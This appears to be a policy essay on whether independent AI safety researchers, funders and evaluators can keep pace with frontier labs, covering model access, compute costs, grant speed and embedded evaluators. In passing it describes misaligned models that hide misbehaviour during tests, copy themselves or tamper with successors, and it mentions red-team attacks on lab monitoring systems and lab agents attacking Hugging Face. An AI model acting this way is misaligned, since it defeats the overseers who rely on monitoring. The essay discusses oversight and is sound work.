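Suppose the best rival model scores 160 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and the leader's best scores 175. The leader can sell a model that scores 161, just above the rival's, and keep its best model secret. If five points equal one doubling of METR's time horizon, as ptd assumes, the 14-point gap means the secret model can handle tasks about seven times as long as the one on sale. Fast progress tends to widen a lead, so outsiders could lose access to the best models late in the crunch period, when they would need them most.

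If the leading labs are only about a month apart, as Cotra expects, this argument implies that they should be selling their best models now. They hold stronger ones back anyway, partly because those models are dangerous. OpenAI did this with Astra, and Anthropic is doing it until it has better safeguards. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on unreleased models and refers to one model only as "Model 2".

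A close race limits how long a lab can withhold a model for its own advantage, but it doesn't guarantee outsiders access. As models get more dangerous, even a lab in a close race will have good reasons to delay a release. Rules that delay sales without delaying internal use would widen the gap between the models labs use internally and the ones outsiders can get.

A delay also costs outsiders more when progress is fast:

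lab's time horizon ÷ outsiders' time horizon = 2^(months of delay ÷ doubling time in months)

At the current doubling time of 3.6 months, a three-month delay means the lab's model can handle tasks 1.8 times as long as the outsiders' model can. With a six-month delay, the ratio is 3.2. If the doubling time halved, the ratio for a six-month delay would be 10.

Restricted releases are a smaller problem for most alignment researchers. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* announced a single model in two versions. Fable is on general sale and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. A researcher studying sycophancy can use Fable, but its safeguards may block a test of whether the model would attack a computer network. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and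 security efforts*, classifiers check the public models' inputs and outputs in real time and block prohibited cyber activity. Cyber evaluators and some early partners get versions with weaker safeguards.

Researchers can use open-weight models without anyone's approval, because the developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it behaves. Once researchers have downloaded a model, the developer cannot take it back and nobody can cap how much they use it. The best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the leading closed models. If progress speeds up, a lag of the same few months will mean a larger gap in capability.

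### What each kind of work needs

| Access | What it allows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| An open-weight model on rented chips | Interpretability, retraining and trials of new methods | Behaviour that appears only in stronger models |
| Paid access to a closed model | Tests of behaviour, attempts to get past safeguards, AI labour for research | The model's internal activity and usually its full reasoning |
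| The weights of a closed model | Interpretability and retraining at the frontier | How the lab trains, monitors and uses the model |
| Employee-like access inside a lab | Checks on training, monitoring, incidents and compute accounts | Freedom to publish everything |

Researchers need access to a model's weights to do interpretability, which involves reading the activity inside the model, and to work on any new training method, which involves changing the model. A lab can let outsiders run these experiments on its own machines, so it need not hand over the weights of a frontier model.

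Paid access is enough for a lot of other work, and its most valuable use may be running research agents. An outside group could replicate Anthropic's automated researchers by using a paid closed model for the agents and having them experiment on small open-weight models.

The final test, on a production model, is harder to do outside a lab. Wen and colleagues found that a method that works on small models may make no measurable difference to a production model. Outsiders can find promising methods and discard bad ones cheaply, but they need a lab's help to learn whether a method works on production models.

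Hidden misalignment is harder still to study from outside, because a model may recognise a test and behave well during it. The model's internal activity and unedited reasoning can reveal the misalignment, but paying customers seldom see either. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning. So a few trusted outsiders can get almost the same access as a company's own staff, though everyone else still has far less.

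### Evaluators inside the labs

Some dangers arise during development, as the Hugging Face incident did, and even full access to the finished model comes too late for those. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a misaligned model might also run unauthorised copies of itself inside the lab, or tamper with its successor. Other risks depend on the lab's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model.

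Embedded evaluators, the outsiders Amodei wants working inside every frontier lab, can see more. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), they can watch models develop during training, follow decisions about how to build and use them, and talk directly to staff.

Short visits by outside researchers have already uncovered new vulnerabilities that no customer could have found. In March, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. In October, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI.

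Anthropic has since made a more lasting arrangement. On 15 October, *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. The team has six members, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* ("Six independent evaluators move in at Anthropic") (Boero, 2026). Anthropic is also working with the consulting firm Accenture and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, and is in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

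No other lab appears to have started giving outsiders the same continuing access. Hiscott and Hendrycks reported in *AISN #83* (2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord, which promises independent audits. The accord is voluntary, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

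### How independent the evaluators are

The terms at Anthropic have improved. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's August report for METR. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it and did neither, but the three reviewers saw only the internal version of the report. Anthropic has no veto over the embedded team's conclusions. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company can still require some redactions.

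METR's November assessments were an early test of what an evaluator with this much access can publish. METR was able to disagree publicly with Anthropic about the early warning threshold, say where redactions mattered and describe in general terms what had been redacted. Anthropic told METR that its heavy redactions protected information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a good reason to redact, since a detailed account of how to speed up research would help every lab, but it means readers have to trust METR's judgement.

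Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that outside researchers shouldn't get the models and the compute. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some lab employees. Gyges thinks that under the rules for financial auditors, METR would probably have to withdraw because of conflicts of interest. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR.

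Gyges published in September, and METR has since disagreed with Anthropic, which counts against the idea that METR's staff are too close to the company to criticise it. The objection about authority still stands. Bank supervisors have legal power to act against a bank, whereas METR can only publish, and Anthropic could end METR's access. The law Amodei proposes would help if it also stopped labs from removing evaluators they dislike.

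Funding raises a similar problem. By Anthropic's own standard, evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. But Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has less reason than a nonprofit to publish findings that might discourage adoption. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them.

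Labs also have good reason not to let in many more people, because every outside group with access gives attackers another way in. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Embedded evaluation will probably remain a job for dozens of people rather than thousands, and it mostly involves checking a lab's work. Anthropic has given some outside researchers employee-level access to do their own safety research, but most will have to work with models that anyone can buy or download.

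### Who has the chips

The labs have less control over chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that the five frontier developers with the most compute together used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. The newer figures in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) are consistent with that estimate. Epoch measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. The last column compares its September estimates with the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents it estimated were running worldwide.

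| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% range | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |
| All five | 6.13 million | | 38% |

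The world total assumes that chips start running about three months after they are sold. If they take six months, only about 12 million were running, and the five had about half of them.

The rest of the chips already run smaller developers' models, open-weight models, social media recommendation systems, and much else. Still, a safety group that wants a few hundred chips can rent them from many companies that have no stake in the race. It doesn't need a frontier lab's permission to do this, as it would to use a frontier model.

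OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and their share may grow quickly. In an Epoch AI illustration, they start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's supply triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. Epoch calls the illustration naive, but both companies are adding compute fast. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times what it spent in 2025. Anthropic has rented an entire data centre from xAI with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, plus part of another, for up to $15 billion a year.

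### What an experiment costs

Those deals give a rough idea of the price of a chip-hour. If the $15 billion paid only for the 300,000 H100-equivalents, Anthropic would be paying $5.70 an hour for each, but the true figure is lower because the deal includes part of a second site. The lower estimate comes from OpenAI, which reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025. Its compute grew from about 390,000 H100-equivalents to 1.74 million during the year, so it paid about $2 an hour for each.

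Small customers don't get the prices OpenAI gets, and rental prices rose by about 30% between the start of 2026 and May. The calculations below use $4 an hour for one H200, which has the same peak speed as an H100 but more memory. The true price could easily be $2 or $6 an hour.

Suppose an outside group wants to run a search like the one Anthropic's agents did, with 1,000 half-hour training runs, each on one H200. The group also needs agents to think of the methods and write the code. Anthropic's agents spent at most 240 agent-hours on about 150 methods, or 1.6 agent-hours per method. Someone should also look at each result, even if only for six minutes.

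| Item | Quantity | Price | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 500 chip-hours | $4 an hour | $2,000 |
| Agents | 1,600 agent-hours | $4 an hour | $6,400 |
| A researcher to check the results | 100 hours | $150 an hour | $15,000 |
| Total | | | $23,400 |

One chip would take three weeks to finish the training runs, and ten chips would take about two days for the same money. The agents could cost more than the training runs. Wen and colleagues' earlier experiment cost about $22.50 per agent-hour, and at that rate 1,600 hours would cost $36,000. Even so, a small nonprofit or a university group could afford the whole project, and the largest expense might well be paying the person who checks the work.

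Experiments on large models cost far more. An experiment that ran for 30 days on 10,000 H200s, less than 1% of the computing power Anthropic had at the end of 2025, would use 7.2 million chip-hours and cost $28.8 million. That is 14,400 times the cost of the 1,000 small runs, but only about five hours of spending under OpenAI's 2026 budget.

| Experiment | Chip-hours | Cost at $4 an hour |
|---|---|---|
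| 1,000 half-hour runs on one chip | 500 | $2,000 |
| 64 chips for a week | 10,752 | $43,000 |
| 1,000 chips for 30 days | 720,000 | $2.9 million |
| 10,000 chips for 30 days | 7.2 million | $28.8 million |

METR, one of the better-funded groups, announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. If it spent all of this on compute, it could pay for two experiments of the largest size, or about 24 of the next size down. It could not train a frontier model, since $71 million is about half a day of OpenAI's compute spending. AI labour is much cheaper. At $4 an hour, $4 million buys a million agent-hours, as many hours as 500 people work in a year.

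Outsiders could make a difference with far less compute than a whole lab has, because labs use only a small part of theirs for safety. Anthropic used about 60% of its compute for research in 2025, and its July estimate was that 6% of research compute went to safety. Applied to the chips it had at the end of 2025, those shares would give safety research the equivalent of about 43,000 H100s. Renting that many at $4 an hour would cost $1.5 billion a year, which is 3% of OpenAI's compute budget and 20 times what METR raised. This estimate is crude because it combines figures from different dates, and Anthropic has more chips now.

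### If the price of compute rises

Chips could become much more expensive during the crunch period, because the price of a chip-hour depends on what people can do with it. If one H200 could run an agent whose work was worth as much as a $150-an-hour researcher's, a company could profit from renting the chip for less than $150 an hour. Labs would use money from investors and customers who expected such profits to compete for chips, and new chip factories take years to build.

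A large rise is not certain. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, and the cost of a given amount of computing keeps falling. Epoch also doubts that the labs can keep quadrupling their compute once they use most of the world's supply, unless AI starts to transform the economy. If it does, demand for chips would be highest just when safety researchers most wanted them.

Outside groups could still afford small experiments even if the price of compute rose tenfold. The 1,000 training runs would cost $20,000, and the agents would cost $64,000 if their fees rose as much. The 10,000-chip experiment would cost $288 million, more than almost any outside group could afford.

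Funders are exposed to this risk because their spending may shift from salaries to compute. When Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), more than 80% of its grant money paid for salaries. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that within a few years most of it might go to paid access to models or rented chips. A funder that had saved $100 million in cash for that moment might be able to buy only a tenth of the compute it had expected.

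Cotra suggests hedging against this by owning chips or by holding shares that rise in value with the price of compute. A funder that owns chips can use them whatever the market price, and can rent them out until it needs them. But the computing power a dollar buys has grown by about 30% a year, so chips bought two years early provide about 40% less for the money. They also need a building, a power supply and people to run them.

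Shares are easier to hold, but they may not keep pace with the price of compute. If that price triples and the shares only double, the funder can buy two-thirds as much compute as before. The shares could also fall just before the funder needs to sell them. Shares in a frontier lab would create a conflict of interest for a funder that pays for evaluations of that lab, so shares in chipmakers or data-centre companies would be better. The money from selling shares would also be no use if the labs had already reserved every chip for years ahead.

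Neither hedge protects access to closed models. A funder can run open-weight models on its own chips, but only the lab that owns a closed model, or a cloud company working with that lab, can run it. A group that relies on a closed model for its research agents therefore also needs a contract that guarantees a set amount of use at a fixed price. It would have to sign that contract while the labs still want its business.

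## Could outside funders and institutes act in time, and would labs use their results?

An outside group needs money before it can sign a contract with a lab or rent chips. For most such groups that money comes from philanthropy, and the largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. It gave more than $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and plans to give more than $1 billion in 2026, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*. In 2017, all donors together gave about $9 million. The field now has much more money, but it may not be able to turn that money into research fast enough.

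### How a grant gets approved

Cotra told 80,000 Hours that grants at Coefficient Giving usually began with a fairly junior employee coming across a proposal. The employee gathered material to convince a manager, who then convinced somebody more senior, and there could be two to four layers. That is a reasonable way to decide on two researchers' salaries, and salaries took more than 80% of the grant money. It would work badly if the right decision were to spend $1 billion on AI labour for one kind of research. Nobody would leave that decision to a junior employee, and Cotra didn't know what process would replace the usual one.

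Cotra wants funders to move money towards AI labour as it becomes useful, starting well before the crunch period. They would track this spending separately, check whether its share of their total spending rises as fast as AI improves, and push grantees to keep testing whether AI can do their work. Some money has already moved this way. Larkin's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) records that MATS, a 12-week training programme for safety researchers, pays each participant $1,250 a week and adds $2,000 a week for compute. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 per project, all of it in credits for the company's own training service.

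The change would be easy for a funder that had largely automated itself. Cotra imagined an AI team with the equivalent of 1,000 people instead of the 45 it had then. The worry is that AI could be excellent at mathematics and technical safety research but still poor at judging grants. The funder's staff would then be unable to tell from their own work that the moment had come, and 45 people would have to allocate billions of dollars.

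AI safety grantmakers are already in short supply. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, guessed that 30 to 60 people do this work full time, which at $1 billion a year in grants comes to $17 million to $33 million each. While working at Coefficient Giving, Hazell regularly saw proposals rejected or delayed too long because nobody had time to assess them, though they were probably good enough to fund. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director there, expects a new AI grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. At those rates, giving away $1 billion in six months would take 20 to 67 people, which might be every AI safety grantmaker there is.

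Hazell and 80,000 Hours were both trying to recruit grantmakers, and 80,000 Hours gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants there, agreed in an earlier forum comment that staffing had limited his team. But when the team looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to fund, a shortage that more grantmakers would not have fixed. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a call for people to found ambitious safety projects, is meant to increase the supply.

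Buying AI labour should take fewer decisions per dollar than hiring people, because a funder can raise the compute budget of a group it already knows. Large grants have also become faster. In July, a new nonprofit called Resolution received $160 million for alignment research from Coefficient Giving, whose chief executive, Alexander Berger, called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet" (Pirate Wires, *Resolution lands $160M commitment*, 2026). The grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. By comparison, Astralis Foundation promises a final decision within eight weeks in *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for proposals offering about $10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million.

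A six-week approval takes up 12% of a 12-month window and 23% of a six-month one. Either delay would be tolerable if work started the next day. But $52 million of Resolution's grant depends on how well it hires and how much compute it needs, so the steps after approval will probably take longer than the approval did.

### The FTX emergency

Coefficient Giving has moved faster than this before. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, its charitable foundation had promised money to hundreds of people, who now either would not get it or feared having to pay it back. Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, put out an emergency call for proposals and needed extra staff to handle the replies. Cotra, who had worked there for six years without making a grant, made about 50 in roughly six weeks.

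That is more than one a day, so an organisation with several layers of approval can move quickly when it has to. Cotra complained that nobody could look into any of the grants very deeply. Many decisions on technical grants in those years depended mainly on whether the applicant was a good researcher who cared about AI safety.

The FTX case was also easier than the crunch period would be, because another funder had already picked these people and they had plans. In the crunch period, a funder would be choosing new work for AI systems that nobody had used for long. If it chose badly, it might pay for a lot of research that looked good but was wrong, since errors in AI-written alignment research can be hard to spot.

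Cotra's next big project took the opposite approach: a narrow, detailed call for harder tests of AI agents, with a written case for why the field needed them. The project took much of the period from late 2023 to mid-2024 and led to $25 million of grants. Cotra conceded that a sceptic could say that funding twice as much across ten areas would have taken far less effort. A funder could get some of the benefits of both approaches by doing the slow thinking now and keeping a list of groups and projects to fund quickly later.

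### Spending too early or too late

Wiblin could imagine a funder dithering for a long time out of fear of a false alarm, in which it spent $10 billion and had nothing to show for it. That is more than twice what philanthropists had given to AI safety in total by mid-2026, which 80,000 Hours puts at under $5 billion. The fear is reasonable, but waiting has a cost too. A funder that compares the two should spend when

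probability that the alarm is real > F ÷ (F + D)

where F is the good lost by spending on a false alarm and D is the good lost by waiting during a real one. Suppose a false alarm would waste 20 units of good and waiting would lose 60. The funder should then act once it thinks the chance of a real alarm is above 25%. It should expect to be wrong quite often.

A funder that spends everything a year too early gets much worse AI labour for its money, because at the current doubling time, the agents on sale a year later can handle tasks ten times as long. But wasting money matters less when there is more of it. In 2026 Coefficient Giving halved the bar its grants must clear, according to the forum post *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*. Each dollar must now do 1,000 times as much good as a dollar given to someone earning $50,000, down from 2,000 times. A wasted dollar therefore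 displaces roughly half as much good as before. If that cuts F from 20 to 10 in the example, the funder should act at 14%.

A funder also doesn't have to spend everything at once. If it has saved $1 billion, it could spend $100 million at the first serious sign of the crunch period and learn which grantees can use AI labour well. A false alarm would then cost it at most $100 million, and much of the research would still be useful.

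An alarm could also turn out to be false because the AI industry crashes, which would shrink donors' fortunes just after they had spent heavily. Austin Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how likely the frontier labs are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One respondent passed on an estimate of 10% from Claude and would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that several of the field's main donors are heavily exposed to AI. The comments also suggest that donors' losses may not matter much, because safety funding would be less valuable if AI had stalled, though safety organisations would still have to survive until the next alarm.

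### How much capacity exists outside the labs

These figures give a rough idea of the scale of independent capacity.

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's planned AI safety spending, 2026 | More than $1 billion |
| Its grant to Resolution | $160 million |
| Commitments that METR raised in six months | About $71 million |
| Coefficient Giving's grant to Redwood Research | $36 million |
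| OpenAI's grant to The Alignment Project | $7.5 million |
| Full-time AI safety grantmakers worldwide | 30 to 60 |
| Places a year in the MATS residency for experienced researchers | Up to 30 |

If 80% of $1 billion went to staff who each cost $250,000 a year, it would support 3,200 people. The number of researchers must be well below that, because the money also pays for policy work, training and advocacy. Anthropic alone has 5,300 employees.

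The UK AI Security Institute does its own research and set up The Alignment Project, a fund for independent work around the world. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI announced a $7.5 million grant to the fund, explaining that no single organisation can make advanced AI safe. The grant equals about 80 minutes of OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026 and is less than 5% of what Resolution received.

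The bills before the US Congress would give the government a much larger testing role. Cotra doubted that the government had regulators with enough technical depth to check how labs divide their work. Officials also face more red tape than companies do in using AI. Cotra feared that regulators would end up with far slower tools than the industry they oversee. A testing institute that can't use the newest agents would fall further behind every month of the crunch period, whatever its budget.

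### Anthropic's flotation

Far more money may be coming. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the company's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, and that this share was worth $112 billion at the offer price when trading began on 19 November. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, and it matches employees' gifts of stock. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimates that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could together give $37 billion to $100 billion a year. If 5% of that went to AI safety, the field would receive $1.9 billion to $5 billion a year. The top of that range would at least equal everything the field had received in its history.

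Little of this money will arrive soon. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. If they can start in April, take three months to choose which groups to support, and those groups take another three months to hire, the work would start in October 2027. The AI Futures Project gives roughly even odds that top-expert-dominating AI will exist by January 2028. Donors could avoid some of the delay by choosing groups now, and established funders could lend against firm pledges.

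Donors may also prefer other causes. Pollard's article is mostly about charities working on poverty and animal welfare, and at least one co-founder plans to give to a US government savings scheme for children. Kumar Garg, whose nonprofit matches donors with scientific projects, told Pollard that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard".

Stan (2026) points out in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of frontier AI increasingly depends on the value of frontier AI companies. The new money would add to this dependence. An evaluator funded by Anthropic's staff would also need other donors for readers to trust its reports on Anthropic.

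### Training people whom the labs then hire

MATS is an example of safety capacity that took years to build and often ends up inside labs. Open Philanthropy first funded it in 2019, with $250,000, when students ran it as a side project. The first cohort had five fellows. MATS now runs several cohorts a year, each with around 100 fellows, and more than 80% of alumni reportedly work full time in AI safety and security. Berger, quoted by Hazell, says alumni make up a meaningful part of the safety staff at some of the biggest companies. Larkin also notes that the programme frequently leads to lab jobs.

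Philanthropists who pay to train independent researchers are partly paying to train the labs' safety staff. The labs could easily hire more of these researchers. Anthropic's fellowship accepts roughly 32 of more than 2,000 applicants, or about 1.6%.

Some researchers leave labs for outside organisations. Coefficient Giving gave start-up money to two people who were leaving a major lab to found one. Catherine Brewer of Coefficient Giving told 80,000 Hours that the grant probably wouldn't have happened if the funder had been slower, because both people had other offers. Resolution says it pays well above the usual nonprofit salary but won't match the equity that frontier labs offer. Equity may become a weaker reason to stay at Anthropic once employees can sell most of it. Spring 2027 would then be a good time for outside groups to recruit, if they have the money ready.

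### How long an outside method takes to reach a lab

Redwood Research's work on "AI control" is one of the clearer cases to trace. Control researchers assume that a model may be trying to do harm and design checks that would stop it. For example, a weaker model that people trust can read code written by a stronger model and flag suspicious parts for a person to inspect. Redwood published its main early paper on control in December 2023. Anthropic was monitoring its internal agents by March 2026, when METR reported on an attempt to defeat the monitoring system. By August, OpenAI was also monitoring its models on a large scale.

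That puts the delay at Anthropic at two years and three months at most, since METR's report shows only that the system existed by then. Redwood may not deserve all the credit, because a lab with thousands of agents would probably have thought of having one model watch another. Probes took about two and a half years to go from Cotra's early discussion of them to fairly standard use.

Either delay is about twice as long as a 12-month window. But labs ran few agents in 2023, so some of the delay occurred because the problem had not yet arisen. A lab might adopt a method within weeks if it already exists when the lab needs it, which is a reason to finish the research early.

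Labs can bring in outside people faster than they can adopt outside methods. After its agents attacked Hugging Face's systems in July, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to investigate, and by early September Stan was writing about Redwood's part in the investigation. Philanthropists had paid for Redwood's expertise long before OpenAI needed it. This is evidence that a lab wants outside help after a public failure, but it is weaker evidence that a lab would accept advice to slow down or spend more on safety.

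### Ten people on the inside

Someone inside the lab has to use an outside method for it to have any effect. In *Ten people on the inside* (January 2025), Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, imagined a lab in a hurry that talks about AI risk in general but doesn't take misalignment seriously, apart from ten employees who do. Shlegeris thought those ten could still build evidence of the danger, add safety measures and do alignment research. They would have little political capital, so they would have to make it easier for the company to let them continue than to fire them. That means their measures would have to be cheap and create little extra work for anyone else.

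This gives outside researchers a clear job: making safety measures easy enough for ten people to install. It also counts against ambitious methods that need a whole company's cooperation. Resolution's search for higher-confidence alignment may be one of these, although a method that helps only in a minority of possible futures can still be the best choice if it helps enough in those.

The replies, some of which appear under *Does this imply that fewer safety people should quit leading labs*, were sceptical. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind thought that almost every useful safety measure disturbs someone else's work, since even asking a colleague how a system works takes up their time. Shah could imagine the ten checking records of internal model use after the fact, and thought a carefully chosen ten might achieve something, though ten picked at random probably wouldn't. Another contributor agreed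 and added that some of the ten would need to be unusually good at office politics.

Shlegeris and Shah also disagreed about how much of a lab's compute ten safety researchers would get. At a lab with 1,000 researchers, they would be 1% of the total. Shlegeris allowed them 3% of the compute, arguing that managers would approve some of their projects for other reasons. Shah guessed 0.3%, because safety teams use less compute than capability teams and the company would value their work less. At OpenAI's planned 2026 spending of $50 billion, 3% would be $1.5 billion and 0.3% would be $150 million. Even on Shah's estimate, ten insiders would control nearly as much compute spending in a year as Resolution's whole grant.

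However, Resolution can count on most of its money, whereas a lab can deny its safety staff compute at any time, as OpenAI did with the Superalignment team. A lab can also fire safety staff, which is sometimes easier, and OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers this autumn, whatever its reason was.

A reckless lab might also stop its own staff from publishing evidence of danger, and dismiss outside evidence because it came from different models. This is a good reason to have safety researchers both inside and outside the labs. Outsiders can publish a finding the lab would rather ignore, and insiders can repeat the test on the lab's own model. One contributor to the discussion usually advised safety staff not to leave a lab that had few of them, but made an exception for Anthropic, where many others would push for the same measures. If that is right, the next safety researcher may do more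 good at a lab with a weak safety team, or outside the labs, than at the lab with the best reputation.

### What has to exist beforehand

Access agreements should come first, because outsiders can't produce them alone. An agreement between a lab and an outside group could specify how much the group may use a model, what it may publish and how much notice the lab must give before ending access. It should also cover how the lab handles the results, for example by reserving time on a production model to test outside methods and naming an employee who must respond to findings within two weeks. If a lab is reluctant to sign now, when an agreement requires little of it, it is unlikely to sign later.

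Funders need to delegate spending authority. A board could approve a list of groups in advance and let two named people release up to $50 million to any of them within a week. The FTX grants were fast because somebody had already done most of the choosing, and an approved list would have the same effect. Resolution's grant took six weeks, and this arrangement would cut that to one.

The groups on the list then have to be able to use the money. A group that has never run more than ten agents will probably waste much of a budget for 10,000. It could test what goes wrong at a larger scale by spending a month's compute budget in a week. People probably won't be able to check the results fast enough, in which case the group should hire and train reviewers before buying more agents. Cotra's separate accounts for AI labour would help a funder see which groups are ready.

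Finally, funders and grantees need to agree on triggers, the specific events that release each part of the money. Without triggers, they would reopen the argument about false alarms at every warning sign. An outside assessor's finding that a lab's progress has doubled might release the first tenth of a reserve, and evidence that AI both writes and reviews most of a lab's code might release the next third. METR's estimate for Anthropic is close enough to the first trigger that a funder with such a plan would probably be spending already.
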